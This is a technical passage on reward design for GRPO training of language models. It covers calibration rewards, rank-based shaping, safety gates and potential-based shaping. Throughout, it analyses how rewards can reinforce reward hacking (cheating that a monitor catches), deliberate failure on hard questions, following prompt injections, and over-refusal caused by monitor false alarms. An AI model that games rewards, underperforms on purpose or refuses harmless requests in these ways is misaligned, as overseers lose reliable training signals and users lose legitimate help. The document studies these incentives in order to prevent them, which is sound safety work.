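| Reward | Brier loss, with division | Brier loss, without | Unusable forecasts, with division | Unusable forecasts, without |
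|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

The untrained model's loss was 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Unusable forecasts, each counted as a loss of 2, explain about half of the gap in the first row but none of the gap in the second. Among forecasts that were usable in both runs, the difference remained significant under both rewards. The accuracy of the model's top choice didn't differ significantly.

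The agents in these runs were overconfident, even though most of the events had more than two outcomes. The proposition doesn't predict this on its own. It also assumes that every response in a group is based on the same evidence, but these agents each ran their own searches. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs.

### When the model rates its own answers

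A model that states confidence in its own answer differs from a forecaster, because some responses in a group can be right and others wrong. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to a correctness reward of 1. A response with confidence q then earns

correct: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong: −q²

The correctness reward is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

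Under RLCR, a calibrated answer with a probability p of being correct earns p² on average, so a better answer always earns more. If the Brier score counts double, the average becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. Deliberate failure then gets a higher reward on hard questions, because it earns 0. Tan and colleagues observed this on the hardest questions in one reading dataset, where doubling the Brier score cut accuracy to 10%, compared with 21% for a reward for correctness alone.

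Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 32 responses per prompt. They dropped the division by the standard deviation, following *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which had trained a forecasting model on the Brier score. They said this might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with a correctness reward alone, while accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the correctness reward. On mathematics, the calibration errors were 0.10 and 0.26, with nearly equal accuracy. On six kinds of questions outside the training data, RLCR's calibration error was still 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness reward alone.

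These results show that the combined reward works without the division. Damani and colleagues never trained RLCR with the division, so the results don't show what effect it would have had. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training with the division as typical for this reward, so "RLCR" can refer to two different updates.

The forecasting derivation applies only partly to this reward. In a group with both right and wrong answers, GRPO divides every response's advantage by the same standard deviation, which preserves the balance between right and wrong answers within that group. But if every response is correct, only the confidence score varies, and the division magnifies the advantage of the most confident response. If every response is wrong, it magnifies the advantage of the least confident response just as much.

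If the stated confidences are close together, these uniform groups dominate. The net push towards higher confidence is then about

pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

where p is the model's success rate on the prompt and K is the group size. At a success rate of 80%, this is 0.17 for groups of eight and less than 0.001 for groups of 32, compared with 0.6 for forecasts of a shared event.

Larger groups help only if the model's answers to the same question vary in correctness. Suppose a model always answers four out of five similar-looking questions correctly and always fails the fifth. If it can't tell them apart, its honest confidence is 80% on each, but every group of responses is entirely right or entirely wrong, so the full distortion returns whatever the group size. Real training questions probably fall between these extremes. In He and colleagues' mathematics experiments, uniform groups were common but a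 minority.

### Possible repairs

Normalizing correctness and confidence separately can also remove the incentive to answer hard questions correctly. Suppose all eight responses to a question state 30% confidence, and only some are correct. The Brier score is −0.49 for the correct answers and −0.09 for the wrong ones, because 30% is further from 100% than from 0%. RLCR adds this score to the correctness reward, so correct answers still come out ahead, at 0.51 to −0.09. After separate normalization with equal weights, the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so the model learns nothing from the group.

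Ma and colleagues avoid this by using the correctness advantage to train the reasoning and the answer, and the confidence advantage to train only the tokens that state the confidence. They also score confidence partly against the group's success rate instead of the single answer's correctness. When answers vary, this rate depends less on chance than a single result does, so the division should distort the target less. This doesn't help when a model repeats the same mistake in every response. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, their method cut an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone. The method changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

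Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can also weaken instructions about how cautious to be. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to decline a question when its confidence is below a stated target. With the division, the model declined about equally often whatever the target was. A common reward for this gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the target. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at 90%. But a group that contains only wrong answers and refusals has just two reward values, so the division removes the difference between these penalties.

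Dropping GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has the most direct evidence of any fix, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. Tan and colleagues trained without the division and still found that some proper scores left models more confident than others did, because the scores punish overstatement and understatement unequally. Dropping the division can also interfere with other rewards in the same run. Without it, Liu and colleagues' tool-calling model never learned the required format. A designer could drop the division for the confidence score alone, or divide by the standard deviation of a large batch, which barely depends on how any one event turns out. Either should preserve the target in theory, but the forecasting experiments compared only GRPO's usual division with none.

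## Ranking responses and putting safety first

The repairs described so far rescale rewards but keep information about their sizes, which rank-based shaping discards. This method sorts the responses in a group by score and replaces each score with a number that depends only on the response's rank. A designer then has to decide which responses should rank above others, but not by how much.

### From evolution strategies to language models

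Shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Ranks also stay the same under any other change that preserves the order of the scores, such as taking the logarithm of positive scores. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives the common version, which ranks N samples from 1 (worst) to N (best) and replaces each score with its rank divided by N, minus 0.5.

The technique comes from evolution strategies, which sample candidate solutions, score them and shift the sampling towards the better ones. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, call it fitness shaping. With K candidates, the one in place i (1 for the best) gets the weight

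max(0, ln(K/2 + 1) − ln i) / Z − 1/K

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all candidates. For K = 8, the weights are about +0.37, +0.16, +0.03 and −0.06 for the top four and −0.125 for each of the bottom four. Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact formula made little difference as long as it used ranks and favoured better ones. It could matter for a safety term, because under this formula a dangerous response in eighth place counts no worse than a mediocre one in fifth.

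*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) explains why scores are ranked. When scores fluctuate wildly, a few extreme ones distort the update, which can make the search unstable or cause it to settle too early on a poor solution.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks in GRPO for a different reason. Reward models mostly learn which of two answers people prefer, so the order in which they rank responses should be more reliable than the distances between their scores. GOPO gives the best response in a group an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them.

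The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction following, with eight responses per prompt. GOPO matched GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. After the same number of steps, GPT-5 preferred the larger GOPO model's summaries in 52% to 61% of comparisons, but its chat replies in 46% to 59%.

GOPO's faster progress may come partly from larger updates, a link Choi and colleagues also make. They calculate that, for groups of K responses, GOPO's squared advantages are on average 4(K + 1)/(3(K − 1)) times GRPO's, or 1.71 times for groups of eight, if GRPO computes its standard deviation with K in the denominator.

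### Relative rewards and win rates

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, propose RLRR, short for reinforcement learning with relative rewards. Its pure version gives the response in place i a reward of (K − i)/(K − 1), which runs from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. Its hybrid version, for tasks with checkable answers, keeps the correctness reward and adds a small bonus for rank:

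correctness + τ · tanh(K/i − 1)

Here tanh rises from 0 towards 1. With τ = 0.1, the bonus is too small to lift a wrong answer above a right one, but it still separates the responses when all of them are right or all are wrong.

In such groups, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel τ and turn the bonus into full-size advantages, some of which would discourage correct answers. RLRR prevents this by clipping advantages to at least −0.001 for correct answers and at most +0.001 for wrong ones.

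A ranking model reads four responses together and puts them in order. RLRR then re-sorts the group, placing correct answers ahead of wrong ones and shorter correct answers ahead of longer ones, with length compared in steps of 2,048 tokens. The ranking model's order settles the remaining ties. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Tasks | GRPO | RLRR, hybrid | RLRR, pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
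| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | Mathematics | 53.4 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| | Logic puzzles | 12.5 | 24.8 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | Mathematics | 62.9 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| | Logic puzzles | 54.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

These gains don't isolate the effect of ranks, because the ranking model also gave RLRR information that GRPO lacked. In a writing test that separates the two effects, Niu and colleagues first converted an existing reward model's scores into ranks, which raised the quality rating from 72.9 to 73.6. With another reward model, the rating rose from 73.1 to 74.7. Using their own ranking model instead raised it to 81.3, so most of the improvement came from that model.

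Another way to rank responses is to compare them in pairs and reward each for the share of comparisons it wins. If an ordinary scorer decides the comparisons, the response ranked i-th wins (K − i)/(K − 1) of them, which equals RLRR's pure reward.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the image generator whose pictures had turned unnaturally dark. They kept the same scorer but converted its scores into win rates, and the darkening shrank substantially. They conclude that relative comparison stabilizes training. A likely reason is that an image with an unusually high score gains no more than any other winner. The reason can't be that win rates ignore tiny differences, because a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 1.

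A judge that sees two responses together may compare them more accurately than one that scores each separately. But *IRPM* (2026) points out that the number of judgments needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the group size. Eight responses need 28 comparisons, and 64 need 2,016.

### Ranks in four small groups

The calculations below normalize ranks the same way GRPO normalizes rewards, and tied responses each get the average of their ranks. With eight responses and no ties, the advantages are ±1.43, ±1.02, ±0.61 and ±0.20.

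**One extreme score**

In the earlier group of eight responses, four pass, four fail honestly, and a monitor catches one of the passing responses cheating. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0.

| Response | Rewards, penalty 2 | Rewards, penalty 10 | Ranks, any penalty above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other passes | +1.06 | +0.52 | +1.12 |
| Four honest failures | −0.35 | +0.22 | −0.45 |
| Caught cheat | −1.77 | −2.45 | −1.57 |

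When responses are ranked, any penalty above 1 puts the cheating response last and raising it further changes nothing, so a large penalty no longer overwhelms the task reward.

If the penalty is slightly too small, ranking can reinforce a cheat that GRPO would discourage. With a penalty of 0.9, the cheat gets a reward of 0.1, just above the honest failures. That is below the group average, so GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.57. Ranking places it fourth of eight and gives it an advantage of +0.22.

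Suppose six clean responses score 0 for safety, a trivial violation scores −0.1 and a grave one scores −10. Normalizing these scores gives the grave violation −2.47 and the trivial one +0.33, almost as much as the +0.36 for clean responses. Normalizing their ranks instead gives the grave violation −1.87, the trivial one −1.34 and clean responses +0.53. The trivial violation is no longer reinforced, but the grave one ranks only one place below it, although the designer rated it a hundred times worse.

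If all eight responses in a group are safe and a learned scorer's ratings of them differ only by noise, ranking still creates full-size gaps between them, as dividing by a tiny standard deviation does. Choi and colleagues present this amplification as a strength when the small differences are reliable. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, warns that when a scorer puts responses in the wrong order, GRPO trains the model in the wrong direction. With ranks, swapping two nearly identical responses does as much harm as swapping two adjacent responses that differ widely.

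A floor on the denominator no longer helps, because eight distinct ranks always have a standard deviation of 2.45, however close the original scores were. The designer has to treat close scores as ties before ranking them. If all eight count as tied, every advantage is zero. GOPO's formula has no rule for ties, so as written it would assign eight different advantages even to eight equal safety scores.

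Suppose an unsafe response has a task score of 0.9, and three safe ones have scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and each earn a bonus w. If the designer ranks the total rewards rather than each reward separately, the unsafe response comes first when w is below 0.3 and last when w is above 0.7. As w increases, the unsafe response's advantage falls in steps through four values, from +1.16 to −1.16, and changing w between steps has no effect.

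If the designer ranks each reward separately, normalizes the ranks and adds them, the unsafe response gets 1.16 − 1.5w. This total again changes smoothly with the weight w, but w = 1 is no longer enough to put safety first, because the unsafe response gets −0.34 and the weakest safe one gets −0.66. RDPO also sorts each reward separately, but it keeps the gaps between scores in compressed form.

For a yes-or-no safety reward on its own, ranking with ties changes nothing, because GRPO's division already cancels the distance between two reward values.

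### A tournament inside the group

A response's rank depends on the other responses, so improving one response can lower another's reward. The usual justification for GRPO's baseline assumes this can't happen. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, published in November 2026, works out what GRPO optimizes in that case.

Subtracting the group mean penalizes a response for raising the rewards of the others in its group. For mean-only advantages, the paper proves that the expected update follows the response's own reward minus 1/(K − 1) times its effect on the total reward of the others. Raising the group's average reward would require a weight of +1 on that effect. GRPO instead maximizes each response's reward minus the average reward of the others. These differences sum to zero across the group, so one can increase only if others decrease.

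For example, suppose two responses with quality scores q₁ and q₂ each get a bonus b for differing from each other. Their rewards are q₁ + b and q₂ + b. The group mean also rises by b, so the bonus cancels, leaving advantages of ±(q₁ − q₂)/2. The same happens to any symmetric pairwise term (one that gives both responses in a pair the same amount), and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restore it.

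In a group of K responses, such a term keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its intended weight, which is a third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight. A designer can compensate by multiplying the term by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight, but no multiplier works for groups of two because the term's weight there is zero.

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer survey questions with the same spread of opinions as people in a given country. The reward penalized responses for giving the same answer as others in the group. When trained using GRPO with groups of two, the model converged on the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With groups of four and eight, the error ended at 0.18. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward and cut the error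 to about 0.08 at every group size. None of their experiments included a safety term.

Win rates behave differently because one response's win is another's loss. Their average in a group is always one half, so training can't raise it. But responses that win more than half of their comparisons still get positive advantages, so GRPO trains the model to produce responses that beat its current ones. According to the paper, win rates are harmless when they are the only reward. The same should hold for ranks, which are win rates on another scale.

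If a designer adds a win-rate term to an ordinary reward and uses mean-only advantages, the term counts K/(K − 1) times as much as its coefficient suggests, where K is the group size. This doubles its weight in groups of two and increases it by only 14% in groups of eight. The average rank reward stays flat whether the model is getting safer or more dangerous, so the designer also has to track the actual violation rate.

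Ranking responses can favour a behaviour that wins most comparisons but has a low average reward because of rare disasters. Suppose a risky behaviour gets a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and −100 in the rest, while a cautious one always gets 0.9. The risky behaviour wins 90% of comparisons, but its average reward is −9.1. In groups of four risky and four cautious responses, the risky ones have an average advantage of +0.74 with ranks, +0.48 with ordinary GRPO and −5.0 when only the mean is subtracted. GRPO's division by the standard deviation already favours the risky behaviour here, and ranking favours it more.

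### Sorting by safety first

A designer who won't trade safety for task performance can rank responses by safety and use the task reward only to break ties. This is a lexicographic order, the kind used in dictionaries, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes moral requirements ordered this way, with lower levels counting only once the higher ones are satisfied.

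For a coding task, the order would be safe passes, safe failures, unsafe passes and unsafe failures. Ranking by total reward gives the same order if the penalty for a violation exceeds the full range of the task reward, as in the last column of the table above. *SPA* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for preference optimization, a different training method that learns from pairs of responses. Its total score puts safety first when the weight on safety is large enough. In ordinary GRPO, such a large weight can leave the task reward with little influence, but using ranks avoids this problem.

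Ranking responses by safety first and task reward second works only if some responses tie on safety. If a safety scorer gives every response a slightly different probability of harm, the task reward never affects the ranking, and the model learns only to improve its safety score. Rounding the scores into bins, as RLRR does with length, restores the ties but loses information. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train models on a judge's estimated probability that a response is safe, and found that turning the probability into a yes-or-no score weakened the safety gain.

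Sorting can also reinforce violations when every response is unsafe, because the task reward then ranks successful cheats above failed ones. One possible fix, based on RLRR's clipping, is to cap the advantage of unsafe responses at +0.001. Training would then still discourage the lowest-ranked cheats without noticeably reinforcing the highest-ranked ones.

RLRR has not been tried with safety as the top sorting criterion. The closest evidence comes from Niu and colleagues, who removed correctness, the top criterion, from the sorting step. Average accuracy on mathematics fell from 47.1% to 45.7%, so the top criterion affected what the model learned. Removing length barely changed accuracy.

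### Gates instead of weights

A gate gives a reward only if a separate condition is met. The simplest safety gate gives the task reward only to safe responses, so a safe response that passes the task gets 1 and all other responses get 0.

This gate gives a response caught cheating the same reward as an honest failure. In Li and colleagues' experiments, giving equal rewards did not reliably prevent cheating even when they checked every pass, but the reflected penalty eliminated it. A gate against cheating therefore probably needs a penalty as well.

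Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of weights and gates, using answer length instead of safety. They reused their mathematics test, which rewards correctness and brevity, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, though it should have made the model favour correctness. On AIME, the share of over-length answers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. There was a clear difference only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

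They then paid the length reward only for correct answers.

| Training | AIME accuracy | Over-length answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Liu and colleagues explain that length is much easier to control than correctness, so the model optimizes for length whatever its weight. The ranking of responses can't be the whole explanation, because at a length weight of 0.5, a long correct answer already earns 1 and a short wrong one only 0.5. The gate goes further by giving a short wrong answer no reward. Lowering the length weight also had a more predictable effect with the gate, steadily increasing the share of long answers.

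The gate improved accuracy, but over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. If the gated reward had been for safety instead of length, the equivalent change would have been more violations. A designer who wants safety first therefore has to make the task reward conditional on safety, the reverse of this test. No experiment here shows that the reversed gate would work as well.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training agents, recommends gating rewards rather than further tuning their weights. Its agent had been raising its total reward through behaviour bonuses while getting worse at the task. This stopped once the bonuses depended on correctness, so here too the gates protected task performance.

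*AUDITPLAN* (2026) gates its safety reward on a correct plan. The model first writes a plan that identifies any threat in the request, then answers. A safe answer earns +2 if the plan is correct but −0.5 if the plan is wrong, which penalizes refusing without understanding the request. An unsafe answer after a correct plan earns −2.

Under those values, an unsafe answer after a wrong plan earns 0, which is more than a safe answer earns after the same plan. *AUDITPLAN* adds separate rewards for safety and other goals, but the safe answer gets the higher total only if it earns over 0.5 more than the unsafe one from these rewards.

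### Closed gates and empty refusals

A gate creates ties, because every response that fails the condition loses the same reward. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts and behaves safely in 10%, independently of whether it succeeds. Adding the gate reduces the share of groups of eight with at least one response that earns the task reward from 83% to 15%. *What Broke & Why* also warns about gates that are almost always closed, and suggests training on good examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

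Several conditions in one gate make this worse because partial progress earns nothing, as with NAVSIM's all-or-nothing score.

Refusals create a different problem. If the task reward is the only reward, a refusal earns nothing and never beats a useful answer. But many designs also pay for safety itself. Suppose a safe response earns 1, plus another 1 if it is useful. A refusal always earns 1. If a monitor flags a fraction f of attempts to help, and a fraction p of the remaining attempts are useful, an attempt earns (1 − f)(1 + p) on average. Trying to help pays only if

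p > f / (1 − f)

If the monitor flags 10% of attempts, attempting is better than refusing only when the model succeeds more than 11% of the time. At a 40% flag rate the threshold is 67%, and at 50% or more, refusing is always at least as good. Sorting by safety first gives the same threshold when an attempt is compared with a refusal, because a refusal ranks above every flagged attempt and ties with every safe failure. False alarms could therefore teach the model to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

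One way to counter this is to score harmful and harmless requests by different rules, as *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) does to keep models from refusing everything. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes an OpenAI method, scores safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and rewards helpfulness only within safety limits. A response can earn the helpfulness reward by fulfilling the request or, when that would be unsafe, by offering a safe alternative. This breaks ties between equally safe responses, since a refusal that points the user to something useful scores higher than a bare refusal.

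*Jev-as-a-Reward* measured how much helpfulness models lose when only safety is rewarded. Rewarding safety alone cut attack success on a Llama model to 4.0% and 15.3% in the two reported results, but all 15 trained checkpoints lost to the original model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a helpfulness reward on harmless and general prompts raised the win rate against the original to 59.4% and 53.2%. On a Qwen model, the same addition still left helpfulness below its original level. In three of the four runs across both models, attack success was no higher than with the safety reward alone.

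## What potential-based shaping can and cannot guarantee

Every safety term discussed so far changes which responses earn the most reward, so a badly designed one can favour the wrong responses. Potential-based shaping adds rewards that provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, and several recent papers on language models cite this proof to support their reward designs. Under GRPO, however, an added reward that meets the proof's conditions usually has no effect, and one that does affect training usually violates those conditions.

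### The theorem

In reinforcement learning, a task is a series of states. In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Many tasks also have a discount factor, γ, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay unless γ = 1.

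Shaping adds a reward to individual steps to speed up learning, but it can accidentally change the objective. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. A language model that earns 0.1 each time it writes that it has checked for safety problems could similarly exploit the reward by repeating the sentence.

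Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to avoid this in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Riding away from the goal now loses as much reward as riding towards it gained, so a full circle gains nothing. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with these rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. No other form of shaping guarantees this in every environment, although another form may be harmless in a particular one. The potential may depend only on the state, and the shaping must use the task's own discount factor. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually end the task.

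The proof is easiest to see by adding up the shaping rewards over N steps:

Σ γⁱ( γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ) ) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so the sum telescopes. If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions cannot affect it. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

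The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies, but not that it speeds up learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering exploration away from useful states. Its pilot ran without shaping, so it does not measure the size of this effect.

Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards to Q-learning produces the same updates as adding the potential Φ(s) to the initial Q-values and using no shaping. Q-values are estimates of future reward for each action in each state, so any speedup from a good potential comes from starting with better estimates. Standard GRPO has no such estimates, so a potential cannot speed up its learning in this way.

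### Where an episode ends

Most tasks end, and then the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

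Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops. This includes attempts that hit a step limit, even if the same state would have a non-zero potential in the middle of a longer attempt.

For a language model, the step limit is the maximum number of tokens. Suppose four responses to a prompt all earn a task reward of 0. Two of them finish and have a final potential of 0. The other two reach the limit, and the code leaves their potential at 0.9. GRPO then gives the cut-off responses an advantage of +0.87 and the finished ones −0.87, which trains the model to write overlong responses. Because the group has only two reward values, a leftover potential of 0.01 would have the same effect.

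The condition on the final potential matters more for text than for bicycles. Each state is the whole text so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it. A designer can therefore write any step rewards as changes in a potential by defining Φ(s) as the sum of the rewards on the way to s. With γ = 1, even the reward of 0.1 for each repeated safety check has this form. That reward still changes the goal because the potential is high when the response ends.

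### One reward per response

Standard GRPO sums each response's rewards and compares the totals within the group. All K responses start from the same prompt, so they share Φ(s₀). The table shows what shaping adds to each total.

| Design of the shaping | Addition to a response's total | Effect under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, zero final potential | −Φ(prompt) | None |
| Discounting in both shaping and total, zero final potential | −Φ(prompt) | None |
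| Discounting in the shaping only, zero final potential | −Φ(prompt) − (1 − γ) · (sum of the potentials in between) | Penalizes length and high potentials |
| No discounting, final potential equal to a safety score v | v − Φ(prompt) | Ordinary safety reward |

In the first two rows, every response in the group receives the same constant, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The guarantee holds, but the shaping leaves every update unchanged, so it doesn't speed up learning. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the same cancellation for any constant that depends only on the problem, and finds that the cancellation removes part of the paper's own reward for reasoning.

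The third row describes a programming mistake that is easy to make. Suppose Φ is an estimate of safety that stays at 0.8 throughout a response, and the code uses γ = 0.99 in the shaping formula but adds the rewards without discounting. A response of 1,000 tokens then loses about 8 points and one of 200 tokens loses about 1.6, on top of the shared constant. A less safe response of 1,000 tokens, with a potential of 0.4, would lose only 4, so the term would penalize the safer of two equally long responses more.

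In the last row, the shaping has become a safety reward like any other, with the problems of weight, saturation and noise that such rewards have. This also happened in a paper that claims the guarantee. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a scorer to judge the quality of a model's reasoning. They gave wrong answers nothing and correct ones

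1 − α + α · (quality score)

where the score lies between 0 and 1 and α is 0.2. They state that this preserves the optimal policies of training on correctness alone, and give a proof based on potentials.

The proof sets the potential of a finished response to its quality score instead of zero. It also lets the potential of an unfinished response depend on whether the final answer will be correct, which the state does not yet determine. A small example shows that the claim is false. Two correct answers with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5 both earn 1 under the original reward, so both are optimal. Under the new reward they earn 0.98 and 0.90, so only the first is optimal.

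The new reward never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, so a model that could produce any text would still maximize it by answering correctly. But a real model can get a higher average reward from reasoning that is correct less often. Reasoning that is correct 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.2 receives an average reward of 0.76, while reasoning that is correct 85% of the time with a score of 0.9 receives 0.83.

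The term nevertheless helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 24.2% accuracy on mathematics with the term and 20.4% when rewarded for correctness alone. A term with a true guarantee would have cancelled, so it could not have produced this gain. When every answer in a group is correct, α cancels, so even this small term acts at full strength.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also cites the theorem for a learned function that supplements a reward model. If such a function adds one number to the score of a whole response, then under GRPO either the number is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels, or it differs between responses and the theorem doesn't apply.

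GRPO can also cancel a term that isn't potential-based and that adds different amounts to the total rewards of different responses. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that add a bonus C to correct answers when the model depends on the order of events in a video. If every correct answer in a group gets the bonus, the group has only two reward values, and C cancels when GRPO normalizes them.

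### Why a safety term cannot be neutral

Suppose an unsafe response passes the task and gets a reward of 1, while a safe response fails and gets 0. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(prompt) from both, so the unsafe response still scores 1 point higher. To make the safe response score higher, the designer has to give it more than 1 extra point relative to the unsafe one. That changes the optimal policy, which a safety term is meant to do, but the theorem shows that potential-based shaping cannot.

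The guarantee is useful only if the task reward already favours safe behaviour. For example, if detected cheating earns less than an honest failure, potential-based rewards could help the model find honest solutions sooner without weakening the penalty for cheating. That penalty has to remain an ordinary reward. The potential can help only if GRPO gives different steps of a response different advantages.

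### A reward at every step

*LLM Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes outcome supervision, which rewards the finished output, from process supervision, which rewards each reasoning step. In a step-level version of GRPO, a step's advantage can depend on the rewards from that step to the end. With no discounting and a zero final potential, the shaping rewards from state sⱼ onwards add up to −Φ(sⱼ), so a response with task reward R contributes R − Φ(sⱼ) at that step.

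The potential now acts as a baseline, like the predictions of PPO's critic. State sⱼ is already fixed when the model chooses its next step, so subtracting Φ(sⱼ) doesn't favour any choice on average. Subtracting it can reduce noise if Φ predicts the task reward well. Suppose Φ is the chance of success, and a response starts at 60%, reaches 90% and then fails. Its first step gets −0.6 and the step that went wrong gets −0.9, so the mistake is penalised more. A safety score is a poor baseline for a task reward because it predicts safety rather than task success.

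How GRPO normalizes the step rewards also matters. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al.) describes a process-supervision variant that pools all the step rewards in a group, subtracts the pool's mean from each reward, and divides the result by the pool's standard deviation. A step's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from that step onward.

For example, an agent encounters a prompt injection in two attempts. It ignores the injection in attempt A and follows it in attempt B. Both attempts take three steps and fail the task, so the task reward is 0 for each. The potential is the estimated probability of finishing safely.

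| Attempt | Step | Potential before the step | Shaping reward | Sum from here to the end | Advantage after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 1 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| | 2 | 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.04 |
| | 3 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.82 |
| B, unsafe | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| | 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| | 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Both attempts earn −0.6 in total, because the last step cancels everything A gained by becoming safer. With one reward per response, the shaping would have no effect. With pooled step rewards, it discourages the later steps of the safe attempt and does not affect the unsafe attempt. This roughly averages out across many attempts of equal length, since any step from A's safer position receives the same deduction. In a single batch, however, it adds noise unrelated to whether those steps were good.

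If the attempts differ in length, the effect no longer averages out. The pool's mean is −Φ₀/n, where Φ₀ is the potential of the prompt and n is the average number of steps. A step with m steps left, counting itself, has this mean subtracted m times, so its advantage is

( mΦ₀/n − Φ(sⱼ) ) / s

where s is the pool's standard deviation. The term mΦ₀/n is a residue of the normalization. If Φ₀ is positive, it favours responses with more steps still to come.

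The residue appears even when the potential contains no information. Suppose Φ is 0.6 in every state until the end, where it drops to 0, and one response takes three steps while another takes one. The shaping rewards are 0, 0 and −0.6 for the long response and −0.6 for the short one. After pooling, the steps of the long response get advantages of +0.87, 0 and −0.87, and the single step of the short one gets −0.87. On the first step, training therefore pushes towards the longer response, and it would push just as strongly if Φ were 0.06 instead of 0.6.

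A designer can remove this residue by subtracting Φ₀ from the potential of every state except the last. The shaping rewards of each response then sum to zero, so their mean over the pool is also zero. In the example with a constant potential, every shaping reward becomes zero. The task reward also leaves a residue if it enters the same pool. Because the average task reward is usually positive, this residue has the opposite effect and penalizes extra steps.

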